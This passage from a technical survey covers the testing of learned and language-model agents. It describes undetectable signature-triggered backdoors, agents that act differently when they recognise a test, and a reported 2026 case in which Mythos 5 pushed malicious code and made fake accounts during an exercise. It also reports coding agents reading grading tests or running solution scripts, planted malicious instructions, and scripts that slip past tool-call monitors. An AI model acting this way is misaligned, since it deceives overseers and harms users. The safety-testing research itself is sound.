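| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Probability that 40 runs all miss it | Average total reward in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | less than one in a million | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 0.17 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.91 | 0.94 |

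The third column follows from the law for random tests, (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín also ran 300 complete acceptance tests for each of two wall positions. The faulty program passed 0.3% of the tests with the wall at 4 and 66.7% with the wall at 8. Both rates agree with the law within sampling error.

With a correct program, the planner went left and collected a total reward of 17.77. With the faulty program, it drove the cart into the wall in every episode and held it there, because the program kept predicting a large reward just beyond the wall.

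The test results were accurate, since with the wall at 8 the program is wrong in only about 1% of runs with random actions. In use it was wrong in every run, because the planner steers towards wherever the program predicts a large reward, and here that prediction was wrong. This violates the assumption of a stable distribution. The agent itself caused the shift, whereas in the earlier example of persistent customers the cause was a change in the outside world.

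The other two environments gave similar results. One is a pendulum with a hard stop. With the stop at 1.4 radians, only 2% of random runs reach it, but the planner with the faulty program hit it every time. The other, the patch field, is a plane with two round sticky patches that freeze anything that touches them. Its state consists of two position variables and two velocity variables. In one typical layout, 14% of random runs touch the near patch and fewer than 1% touch the far one. Forty runs therefore almost always reveal the near patch, but they miss the far one roughly 70% of the time. A tester can't multiply the chances of missing each patch to get the chance of missing both, because a vehicle stuck at the near patch never reaches the far one.

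Aguilar Martín then gave language models 40 random runs and a description that omitted the wall, and had them write the program. The same 40 runs served as the acceptance test. With the wall at 8, 20 of 40 independent samples of 40 runs contained no contact with it. In all 20 cases the model wrote a program without a wall, the program passed, and the planner failed. These samples would look the same if the track had no wall, so no learner could have inferred the wall from them. Testing on 40 fresh runs would reduce the probability that the wall goes undetected from 63% to 40%, because all 80 runs would then have to miss it.

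When the sample included a contact with the wall or the stop, GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Some of the failed programs violated uniformity. One program, for a wall at 4, stopped the cart only if it arrived within 0.15 of the wall at a speed of at most 2.5, so it handled the kind of collision in its sample correctly and others wrongly. The acceptance test rejected this program and others like it. For two-dimensional regions such as the round patches, the models did not recover the rule in any of 156 attempts, even though the samples contained contacts.

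The harm from the missing wall depends on the planner. A second type of planner seldom looked far enough ahead to find the false reward and lost almost nothing. Aguilar Martín also changed the first planner so that it records where a prediction has failed and cuts short any plan that crosses that place. One collision was then enough to correct its behaviour on the cart and the pendulum. The change worked less well with a round patch, and in the most distant position it failed in 7 of 20 episodes.

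### How much room an error needs

A missing wall is easy to overlook because the program is exactly right everywhere else. Aguilar Martín proves that a smooth model cannot be wrong in this way. Suppose that the real environment and the program both have Lipschitz constant at most L, and that they differ by η at some point. Their difference can change at a rate of at most 2L, so it stays above the tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

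(η − ε)/(2L)

With d state variables and m action variables, and away from the edges of the space, the region of disagreement therefore has a volume of at least

((η − ε)/L)^(d+m)

Aguilar Martín calls this the localization budget. The cart has two state variables and one action variable, and the missing wall causes an error of up to 4.2. With a tolerance of 0.01 and L = 5.77, this error would fill a cube with sides of about 0.73. To fit it into a thousandth of that volume, L would have to be ten times as large.

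The Lipschitz bound fails at the wall because the wall sets the cart's speed to zero instantly. Two carts can be arbitrarily close together, one just short of the wall and one touching it, and still have very different speeds at the next step. No finite L allows such a jump, so the region of disagreement has no minimum size. A kink, such as the one that occurs when a motor reaches its maximum power, is continuous, and the bound still applies to it.

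Other errors were easier to find or did less harm. When Aguilar Martín replaced the wall with a smooth zone of extra drag in the same place, 18% of random runs revealed it, compared with 14% for the wall, and a mild version did not worsen the planner's performance. Doubling the drag everywhere produced an error that every run revealed. A stricter tolerance helps with widespread errors like this one, but varying it from 0.3 down to a billionth did not change how often the test caught the wall.

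For smooth systems, then, the test budget supports the uniformity hypothesis, and the acceptance test provides some guarantee. On the cart, it excludes with high probability any pair of environment and program with L up to 5.77 and an error as large as the wall's in the region that random runs visit often enough. But only 1.9% of the points where the misled planner queried the program lie in that region. More tests help slowly, because the largest L they can exclude grows only as N^(1/(d+m)). For the cart, a thousand times as many runs would exclude errors ten times as steep.

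These environments are small and simulated, and the faulty component is a program, which, unlike a smooth network, can contain an exact exception. The result also matters for neural policies, because an environment can change abruptly, as when a robot hits a wall or a vehicle loses its grip. Such jumps break the smoothness assumption even if the policy satisfies it.

### Does an agent that handles a hard case also handle easier ones?

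Testers of self-driving cars often concentrate on dangerous situations, assuming that a car that copes with those will cope with milder ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot "rational" if this assumption holds for it. Like regularity, rationality lets testers extend results from some cases to others, but from hard cases to easy ones rather than from small cases to large ones. If an autopilot is rational, testers need to run only the hardest cases.

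Li and colleagues call one test at least as hard as another if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. For example, when a car has to merge into a main road, bringing an approaching vehicle closer removes some of the safe responses and adds none. An autopilot that passes the harder test could therefore pass the easier one by responding the same way, but it may respond differently and fail. It might give way to a vehicle that is close, but try to go first when the vehicle is further away and misjudge the gap.

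A second assumption, called determinacy, is that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if the test started from any point along the way. One successful run would then count as a test of every situation it passed through. An autopilot whose choices depend on chance or memory can lack this property, much as an agent with hidden state violates the testability hypothesis.

Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots, and most of them lacked these properties. The experiments use simple conflicts with one other vehicle, for which one can calculate the hardest case that a car with given brakes and acceleration can still handle. This calculation matters because a crash that no driver could have avoided isn't evidence against the autopilot. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) had applied the same principle to four open autopilots, so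 a safe response existed for every failure it found.

A car may pass an easy test by luck. Suppose a merging car and another vehicle travel at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, the merging car will pass the test even if it ignores the other vehicle. Li and colleagues therefore count a test as relevant only if the car must change its speed to pass.

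They conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees for autopilots, and they recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the required failure rate for safety-critical tasks at about 10⁻⁸ per hour and considers it unachievable for current AI components. The autopilot experiments are direct evidence against a common testing assumption, but weaker evidence about learning itself, because autopilots usually combine trained networks with hand-written rules, and either part may cause an inconsistent choice.

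### Searching for failures

Where uniformity is doubtful, a tester can look for the exceptions. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this and applies it to agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. First, a simple search program plays the level, going back a few steps whenever the character dies, until it finds a complete solution. The states it had to go back to are called "boundary states", where the game is not yet lost but a wrong action can make losing certain. The testers then start the trained agent in these states, or slightly before or after them, and let it play on.

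The game may respond to an action in several ways, so the search repeats each action. It needs 22 attempts to see an outcome of probability 0.1 at least once with 90% confidence, by the same calculation as for random tests. The second stage uses fuzzing, the automatic generation of many varied inputs. It randomly changes the solution and keeps the variants that get far and visit new parts of the level. It then runs the agent from many points along these variants and compares the agent's scores with the variants' own scores.

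Hamlet and Taylor found that testing by classes has a real advantage only when it concentrates on inputs that are likely to fail. Searching for boundary states can find such inputs without knowledge of the agent's faults. But all the safety tests start from states on or near one solution, so they may miss dangers that an agent would face on another route through the level. And because the tester chose the states for their difficulty, the share of passed tests is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary play.

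*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that supports such searches and two other kinds of test. Adversarial tests give the agent misleading observations, such as a false altitude for a landing spacecraft. Metamorphic tests change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If gravity doubles, for instance, the spacecraft should use more thrust.

Metamorphic tests can check uniformity directly. A tester could reword a customer's message in a hundred ways and see whether the refund agent ever changes its answer. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because any change refutes the assumption that wording is irrelevant. If the answer never changes, the assumption has passed a hundred tests but remains unproven. Gross and colleagues add that many metamorphic relations reveal few faults because they are trivial or too loose.

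Some searches have produced mild evidence for uniformity. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that generates traffic scenarios. Of its 330 scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct. The other 48 repeated the four with changes to objects that didn't affect the car's decisions. As a uniformity hypothesis would predict, the accidents in these cases still happened despite the changes.

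One such search succeeded in the board game Go. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, mainly by threatening a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to protect. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but a person who learned its method could use it against KataGo without a computer's help. In 2024, a follow-up study tested several defences, including training on such positions. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers could still win. These results are for the programs of that time, and today's may not have the same weakness.

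KataGo violated the hard-to-easy assumption, since it could beat excellent players but lost to a bad one. The weakness arose from ordinary training, without anyone planting it, and millions of ordinary games had not exposed it because normal opponents do not play the way the bad player did.

### A fault that no efficient test can find

A search may fail even if the tester is clever and has plenty of computing power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the supplier of a trained model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient black-box test will reveal. The proof uses digital signatures, which are short codes that only the owner of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anybody can check with the matching public key.

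Suppose a dishonest supplier builds a refund agent that checks whether the last characters of a customer's message are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, the agent pays, and otherwise it behaves perfectly. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the payment. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for the signature schemes in common use. If they are right, no test procedure that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish this agent from an honest one.

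Random tests give a correct bound for ordinary customers, who will almost never send a valid signature by accident. But the bound doesn't cover the supplier, who can trigger a wrongful payment at will. A complete test suite with a large enough bound on the number of states would include a valid signature, but it would contain far more sequences than anyone could run. Reading the weights might reveal the check, although Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, for some simple types of model, a supplier can hide such behaviour even from someone who has the weights.

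This worst-case construction rules out a general method for certifying untrusted agents by black-box testing. But there is no evidence that ordinary training produces signature checks, so developers who train their own agents have much less reason to worry about such checks than those who buy agents from a source they don't trust.

### Agents that respond to the test setting

An agent doesn't need a secret code to behave differently in tests if the tests look different from ordinary use. The shop's test customers might all have account numbers that start with 000, for example, or never make spelling mistakes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses what testers can conclude about such an agent. A "hypothesis" in this analysis is a complete account of how the agent behaves in all situations, perhaps because of a goal or a set of rules. The argument has three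 premises:

- The tester observes only finitely many histories.
- The agent's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with whether a test is taking place.
- There are two different hypotheses under which the agent behaves identically in every tested history but differently in some others.

Both hypotheses therefore give every possible test result the same probability. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the agent's actions, averaged over the possible signals, and all of these are the same under both hypotheses. So no analysis of the test results can distinguish the two hypotheses, which Santos-Grueiro calls "normative indistinguishability".

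The third premise already assumes most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The agent that counts its inputs and misbehaves after the longest test satisfies this premise without any signal. But the signal also undermines random testing. If the agent can recognise a test, the tested conversations are not a fair sample of the real ones, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

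Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much the agent's behaviour can differ. Let I be the information that everything the agent observes gives it about whether it is in a test, when tests and real use are equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most

√(2I)

Measured in nats, I ≈ 0.69 for an agent that can always recognise a test. To ensure that the probability of a payment differs by at most 0.001 between the two settings, the tester would have to keep I below 0.0000005. It would be very hard to show that test conversations are that realistic. However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the difference, and an agent that ignores the signal behaves the same way in both settings.

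A simulation illustrates the problem. An agent crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles, and in all the test layouts blue guardrails surround the bridge. In use, the guardrails are there only half the time. Santos-Grueiro compared an agent that always avoids the lava with one that takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails:

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
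| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. The usual calculation from the second agent's test results gives an upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, but its failure rate in use is more than 3,000 times that bound.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and with another when told that it was in real use. On new questions with the original instructions, it chose the right label every time. With reworded instructions, it was right only 15.9% of the time, and about two thirds of its answers contained neither label. The model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the general idea of being tested.

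Both agents behave as they do because someone built them that way. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two ways a similar dependence could arise without anyone intending it. In fragility, an agent relies on some regular feature of the tests and fails when it is missing, as an agent might if it used the guardrails to find the bridge. In strategic dependence, the agent pursues different objectives in the two settings. Test results alone can't distinguish these cases, although a developer would want to respond to them differently.

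### The 2026 replays

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell what role the test setting plays in a real system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

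If each run independently had a nine-in-43 chance of such behaviour, a single run would show nothing 79% of the time, and ten runs would all look harmless about 10% of the time. One pass is therefore weak evidence of how this agent will behave, even in the same exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why the model had attacked. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In its reasoning, the model often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

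The researchers also edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The edit should have lowered the rate if the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, so this suggests that the model's remarks about simulation were a justification more than a cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the replays were in fact simulated and the model may have had other clues that they were.

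Mythos 5 misbehaved in the test, so the replays are not a clear example of an agent that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A passed test is harder to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%. Newer models may attack less because they are better trained or because they recognise more readily that they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models attack less because they recognise the test, the low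 rates may not carry over to real use.

### Agents that do satisfy the assumptions

Designers can sometimes make an assumption true. Badings and colleagues penalised large Lipschitz constants during training and obtained policies smooth enough to verify. The localization budget then ensures that no large error is confined to a tiny region. Kresse and colleagues' controllers take a single action throughout each box of the state space, so one test per box determines the controller's action everywhere in that box. For rules about single actions, the architecture therefore guarantees uniformity. Neither approach has yet produced verified agents on the scale of an autopilot or a language model, and even a smooth policy can produce abrupt changes in outcome if the environment contains, for example, a wall.

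There is also good evidence that ordinary training can produce a regular rule. Some of Papazov and colleagues' addition networks handled numbers more than a thousand times as long as any they were trained on, and the spurious controllers were built by hand rather than trained. In most attempts on the cart and the pendulum, Aguilar Martín's language models inferred an exact rule for all collisions from a few examples. Both results count against the view that a learner only memorises the situations it has seen.

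But the same kind of training does not always produce a regular network. Four of the binary addition networks failed on repeated digits. A tester who had tried only random numbers could not have told them from the five good networks.

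## How are language-model agents tested against rules, and what do the results show?

A tester can describe all the inputs of an addition network, but a language-model agent takes free text, which has no complete list of possible messages and no useful measure of distance between them. The agent may also respond differently each time it receives the same message. A tester can still check the agent's use of tools exactly. When the agent calls a payment system or a database, the surrounding software can record the tool's name, the arguments and the result. These records form a trace, which the tester can check against a formula or an automaton, as with the answers of the simpler refund agent.

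Suppose the shop's agent is now a language model with two tools. *Check* verifies a customer's identity and returns "passed" or "failed", and *refund* sends a customer money. The conversations are free text, but the traces are short sequences such as *check(Ann) passed, refund(Ann)*.

### Writing the refund rule over tool calls

The rule that no refund may come before an identity check becomes

for every customer c: (not refund(c)) W verified(c)

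Here refund(c) is true at a step where the agent refunds c, and verified(c) is true at a step where a check on c returns "passed". W is the weak "until", as before. The customers' names come from the trace, so there are finitely many, and a program can check the formula for each customer.

In *AgentLTL*, people write such rules directly in terms of tool names and arguments. This avoids a known difficulty in translating English into logic, which is working out what event each phrase refers to. But the writer still has to choose the right operators, and several natural choices give wrong verdicts:

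| Formula | Trace | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before(check, refund) | check(Ann) failed | rejected |
| Before(check, refund) | check(Ann) failed, refund(Ann) | accepted |
| Before(check, refund) | check(Ann) passed, refund(Bob) | accepted |
| (not Called(refund)) W Called(check) | refund(Ann), check(Ann) passed | accepted |
| G (refund implies X ((not refund) W check)) | check(Ann) passed, refund(Ann) | rejected |

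"Before" compares the first call of each tool and is false if the agent never calls one of them. It therefore rejects an agent that correctly refuses a stranger, and it does not test who passed the check. "Called(check)" is true if the trace contains a check anywhere, so it is already true at the first step, even if the check comes after the refund.

The last formula expresses the earlier rule of one payment per check. In a finite trace, "next" (X) is false at the final step because no step follows, so the formula rejects every conversation that ends with a refund. Replacing X with "not X not" fixes this. Checking a formula against a few sample traces like these exposes such mistakes, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

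Even a correct formula covers only the tools. An agent that promises a customer money and never sends it breaks no rule about *refund*.

### How well models follow a prescribed procedure

*AgentLTL* tests models on 12 task templates that resemble common agent work, such as handling every item on a list. The tools do simple arithmetic and have neutral names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. Each task requires between 2 and 50 calls. A program carries out the procedure and uses its own trace to derive constraints on which branch to take, which arguments to use, how often to call each tool and in what order. The compliance score is the weighted share of these constraints that the agent's trace satisfies.

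Each of seven models completed 360 runs without intervention:

| Model | Compliance score | Checks on overall order passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 62% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 69% | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 45% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 29% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 15% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 11% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 12% | 56% |

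A compliance score of 0.91 is an average over many constraints, not the share of runs in which the model obeyed the procedure. A model can satisfy most of the constraints and still call the tools in the wrong order in nearly every run. A team that cares about one rule should therefore count violations of that rule separately.

Many of the ordering failures seem to come from models that issue several calls at once when the procedure requires them in sequence. This may be harmless in arithmetic, but an agent that issues *check* and *refund* together sends the money before it knows the result of the check.

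The score can also serve as a training reward. After this training, a small model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. On templates unlike any in its training, correct answers rose from 13% to 47%, so the model had learned more than particular sequences of calls. It still never produced a correct answer on one template, which combines nested loops with branching.

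### Three verdicts instead of two

A language model samples its answers, so one run per test is not enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures how much outcomes vary between runs. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The paper's overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Across 15 models released over 24 months, this score improved much less than accuracy. The score excludes rule violations because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures.

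*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) turns repeated runs into one of three verdicts. The tester sets a required pass rate and computes a 95% confidence interval from the runs. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict is "inconclusive" after 50 or 100 runs and "pass" after 200. If the required rate is 99.9%, the agent needs 3,838 runs without a violation to pass. That is more than the 2,995 in the zero-failure calculation, mainly because this interval is two-sided.

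A sequential test can stop earlier. Abraham Wald's version, which Bhardwaj adapts, compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent passes 90% of runs or only 80%. A failure is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, so each failure multiplies the evidence for 80% by 2, while each pass multiplies it by 8/9. The tester passes the agent when the product falls to about 0.105 and fails it when the product reaches 18. Twenty passes in a row are therefore enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. These limits keep the chance of failing a 90% agent near 5% and the chance of passing an 80% agent near 10%. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average under either hypothesis, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% agent, but that does not follow from the paper's own formula.)

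Twenty passes are weak evidence that an agent follows a safety rule. If runs are independent, an agent that breaks the rule in 5% of them still has about a 36% chance of passing all twenty. To distinguish a 99.9% pass rate from a 99.8% one with the same error limits, the tester needs at least 2,248 passes in a row.

### What the savings and guarantees assume

Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time, 78% fewer than a fixed test of 100. But every run in the experiment had passed, so the test's settings alone determined when it stopped, and there was no drop in the pass rate for either method to detect.

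The system also summarises each trace in 14 numbers, such as its length, its cost and how often the agent used each tool, and tests whether their averages have shifted. This method reported changes 86% of the time. Such a change may be harmless and isn't evidence that the agent has broken a rule. The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded traces without running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that old traces can't show whether a new version has become worse, because the new version hasn't produced any traces yet. Experiments with deliberately inserted faults were still in preparation.

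The statistical guarantees assume that runs are independent and have the same probability of passing. This assumption fails if the provider reuses earlier answers or updates the model during the test.

Each verdict also concerns a single scenario, meaning one fixed input. A hundred runs on one message show how much the agent varies on that message but say little about other messages. If the tester draws m conversations at random and runs each r times, the variance of the estimated violation rate is

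(variance between conversations)/m + (average variance within a conversation)/(m · r)

For a fixed total of m · r runs, this is smallest when r is 1. A tester who wants the rate across all customers should therefore use a new conversation for every run. Repeating the same conversation is more useful for investigating a known problem.

### Choosing a subset of tests

Running one agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair problems, costs about $225. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) examined whether a subset of tasks could replace a full benchmark. They compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, plus a baseline that uses other agents' past results, on ten benchmarks with published results for 12 to 101 agents each. They measured error as the difference between an agent's success rate on the chosen tasks and its rate on the full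 benchmark.

The table gives the median error in percentage points when the subset contains 20% of the tasks. The benchmarks cover software repair, programming contests (USACO), conversations with airline customers (TAU-bench) and web navigation (Mind2Web).

| Strategy | SWE-bench Verified | USACO | TAU-bench | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| One task from each category in turn | 1.8 | 13.8 | 13.0 | 1.7 |
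| One task from each cluster of similar texts in turn | 14.0 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Most unusual tasks first | 8.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a language model | 25.8 | 29.3 | 14.0 | 26.5 |

Every strategy except random choice relies on an unstated uniformity hypothesis, and the study in effect measures how wrong these hypotheses are. The cluster strategy, for instance, first picks the tasks in each cluster that have varied wording and contain error messages. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks it chose produced a median of about 41 failures, compared with 27 for a random choice. This preference wouldn't matter if the clusters were uniform, so tasks in the same cluster differed systematically.

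Task length also clearly helps to predict failure within individual categories, though the short and long groups each include both successes and failures. Among tasks that concerned the web framework Django and named no error, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 shortest and 7 of the 14 longest.

Choosing tasks by category also distorts the sample. SWE-bench Verified has 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. A 100-task subset that includes a task from every category must include all 30 of those tasks, which make up 6% of the benchmark but 30% of the subset. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was still accurate. On USACO, choosing by category selected tasks that were much harder than average, and its estimate was far less accurate than that of random selection.

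Choosing tasks at random requires no assumptions about them. For a random sample of 100 of the 500 tasks and the benchmark's typical failure rate of 27%, standard sampling theory predicts an average error of 3.2 percentage points, almost exactly what Asgari and colleagues observed. A tester can calculate such a margin of error for a previously untested agent. The category strategy had the best average rank for estimating success rates, but its margin of error for a new agent depends on that agent resembling the earlier ones.

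Choosing the hardest tasks gives poor estimates but finds failures efficiently, as Hamlet and Taylor's analysis would suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, this method exposed 53 failures in 100 tasks, nearly twice as many as choosing tasks at random.

All of this concerns ordinary task failures, which typically occur at rates of 27% to 77% on these benchmarks. If an agent breaks the refund rule once in 1,000 conversations, even an error of 1.8 percentage points is 18 times the rate the shop wants to estimate.

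### Correct results from unacceptable behaviour

An agent can deliver the right result while breaking rules. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran coding agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded the programs they started, the files they opened and the servers they contacted. They examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16 of these, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as unnecessary web searches. In six, the agent had read the tests that would grade its work. In 15, at least one run had reached the result without some or all of the developers' guidance, including two in which the agent had run the benchmark's solution script. All the cases involving grading tests or solution scripts came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

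These labels depend on the judgement of two people, who disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations. Some of the behaviour is mild, and a combination counts if it appears in at least one of three runs. But a tester who checked only the results would have missed all of this behaviour.

In one task, the agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. The guidance was to look up each reference's identifier. In one run, the agent instead picked out three references because their identifiers looked odd and it found no exact match for their titles. It was right and passed all nine tests. But it might have missed an invented reference with an ordinary-looking identifier, so this pass is poor evidence of how it would do on other bibliographies.

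Rules over tool calls can also miss violations when an agent runs a script, because the agent's own log records one call, whatever the script does. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a script described as refreshing a cache that also uploads the user's private keys. The agent's log shows a single successful command. Similarly, if the refund agent could run a script that contacts the bank directly, it could pay a stranger without calling *refund*. The formula's verdict is reliable only if every payment has to go through the recorded tool.

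Rules about files, programs and network connections catch more, but they too cover only what their writers anticipated. In 25 runs with malicious instructions planted in the guidance, the agent carried out the attack 18 times, and Bühler and colleagues' general rules detected 14 of these attacks. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs of the experiment. All four missed attacks changed a setting inside the agent's permitted folder, which would do harm only later.

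### Deciding what counts as a failure

A tester can use a formula to determine whether a check came before a refund, but not whether the agent explained the shop's policy fairly. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct, is especially severe for language-model agents because many different answers can be acceptable, depending on the wording, the context and the user. They also note that no widely accepted standard exists for when a set of agent tests is sufficient. Developers decide for each project matters such as which unusual cases to include and how many failures to tolerate.

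Testers often use another language model as the judge, as Rabanser and colleagues do to detect rule violations. One experiment in *AgentLTL* shows how hard it is to validate such a judge. Agents answered questions about software projects, and a formal rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to have appeared in some tool's output. The rule and a language-model judge agreed on 77.6% of the traces. But the rule accepted 20.9% of the traces and the judge accepted 6.4%, and at those rates they would agree on about 75% by chance.

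The formal rule was flawed because an agent could satisfy it by refusing to answer. When the agents were told more strictly to use only what they had found, the larger models produced more traces that met the rule, but most of the additional traces were refusals.

A judge's errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge detects 90% of these violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It will report about 109 violations, of which only nine are real. Unless someone checks the flagged conversations by hand, the estimated violation rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

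### Estimated rates and comparisons

A defensible test of the refund agent would run it once on each of a random sample of recent conversations, record the payments at the payment system and apply the formula to every trace. If none of about 3,000 traces breaks the rule, the earlier bound of one in 1,000 applies to this version of the agent and this mix of customers, provided that the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

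Testers can also compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks, which makes it less important that those tasks match real use. But the comparison still requires many runs when violations are rare. Bhardwaj's formula gives about 2,500 runs of each version to distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

The ranking of models also depends on what the tester measures. In the experiments with prescribed procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than Qwen3-Next-80B on correct answers (94% to 43%) but lower on the order of its calls (15% to 69%).

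## Is it easier to guarantee an enforcer than the agent?

The shop could control what reaches the payment system instead of trying to establish what its agent will do. Suppose every action the agent proposes first goes to an enforcer, a small program that tracks whether the refund rule's automaton is in state Unverified or Verified. If the agent proposes *pay* in Unverified, the enforcer sends *refuse* instead. It lets everything else through. With the enforcer in place, the agent that gives in at the sixth *ask* never pays a stranger. Neither does the agent with a hidden signature check, which no efficient black-box test could have exposed.

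The guarantee now depends on the enforcer, not the policy. The enforcer has only three inputs: an identity check, a request the agent proposes to refuse, and a request it proposes to pay. If the enforcer has no more than two states, five tests of at most three steps prove it correct by the W-method. A programmer can confirm the number of states by reading the code.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the enforcer. A script that contacts the bank directly would do this, so the shop should give the bank's credentials only to the enforcer. The agent must not be able to change the enforcer's code or its record of identity checks either.

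### Shields that plan ahead

The refund agent can always refuse, so its enforcer can wait until the agent proposes something forbidden. For a car heading towards a cliff, that would be too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes an enforcer that plans ahead, called a shield.

In their example, an agent learns to control the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank while using as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. A program computes the shield as follows:

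1. It turns the rule into an automaton, which tracks how recently the valve has switched and rejects any trace that breaks a limit.
2. It takes a second automaton as a model of the environment, showing which water levels can follow which. This model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank might do.
3. It combines the two into a game with 602 states. At each step, the environment picks any water level the model allows, and the agent then opens or closes the valve.
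4. It marks the states that break the rule, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the "winning region", where the agent can keep the rule forever.
5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If nobody draws water, three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which is safe if the tank starts at 93 litres but not at 94. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed.

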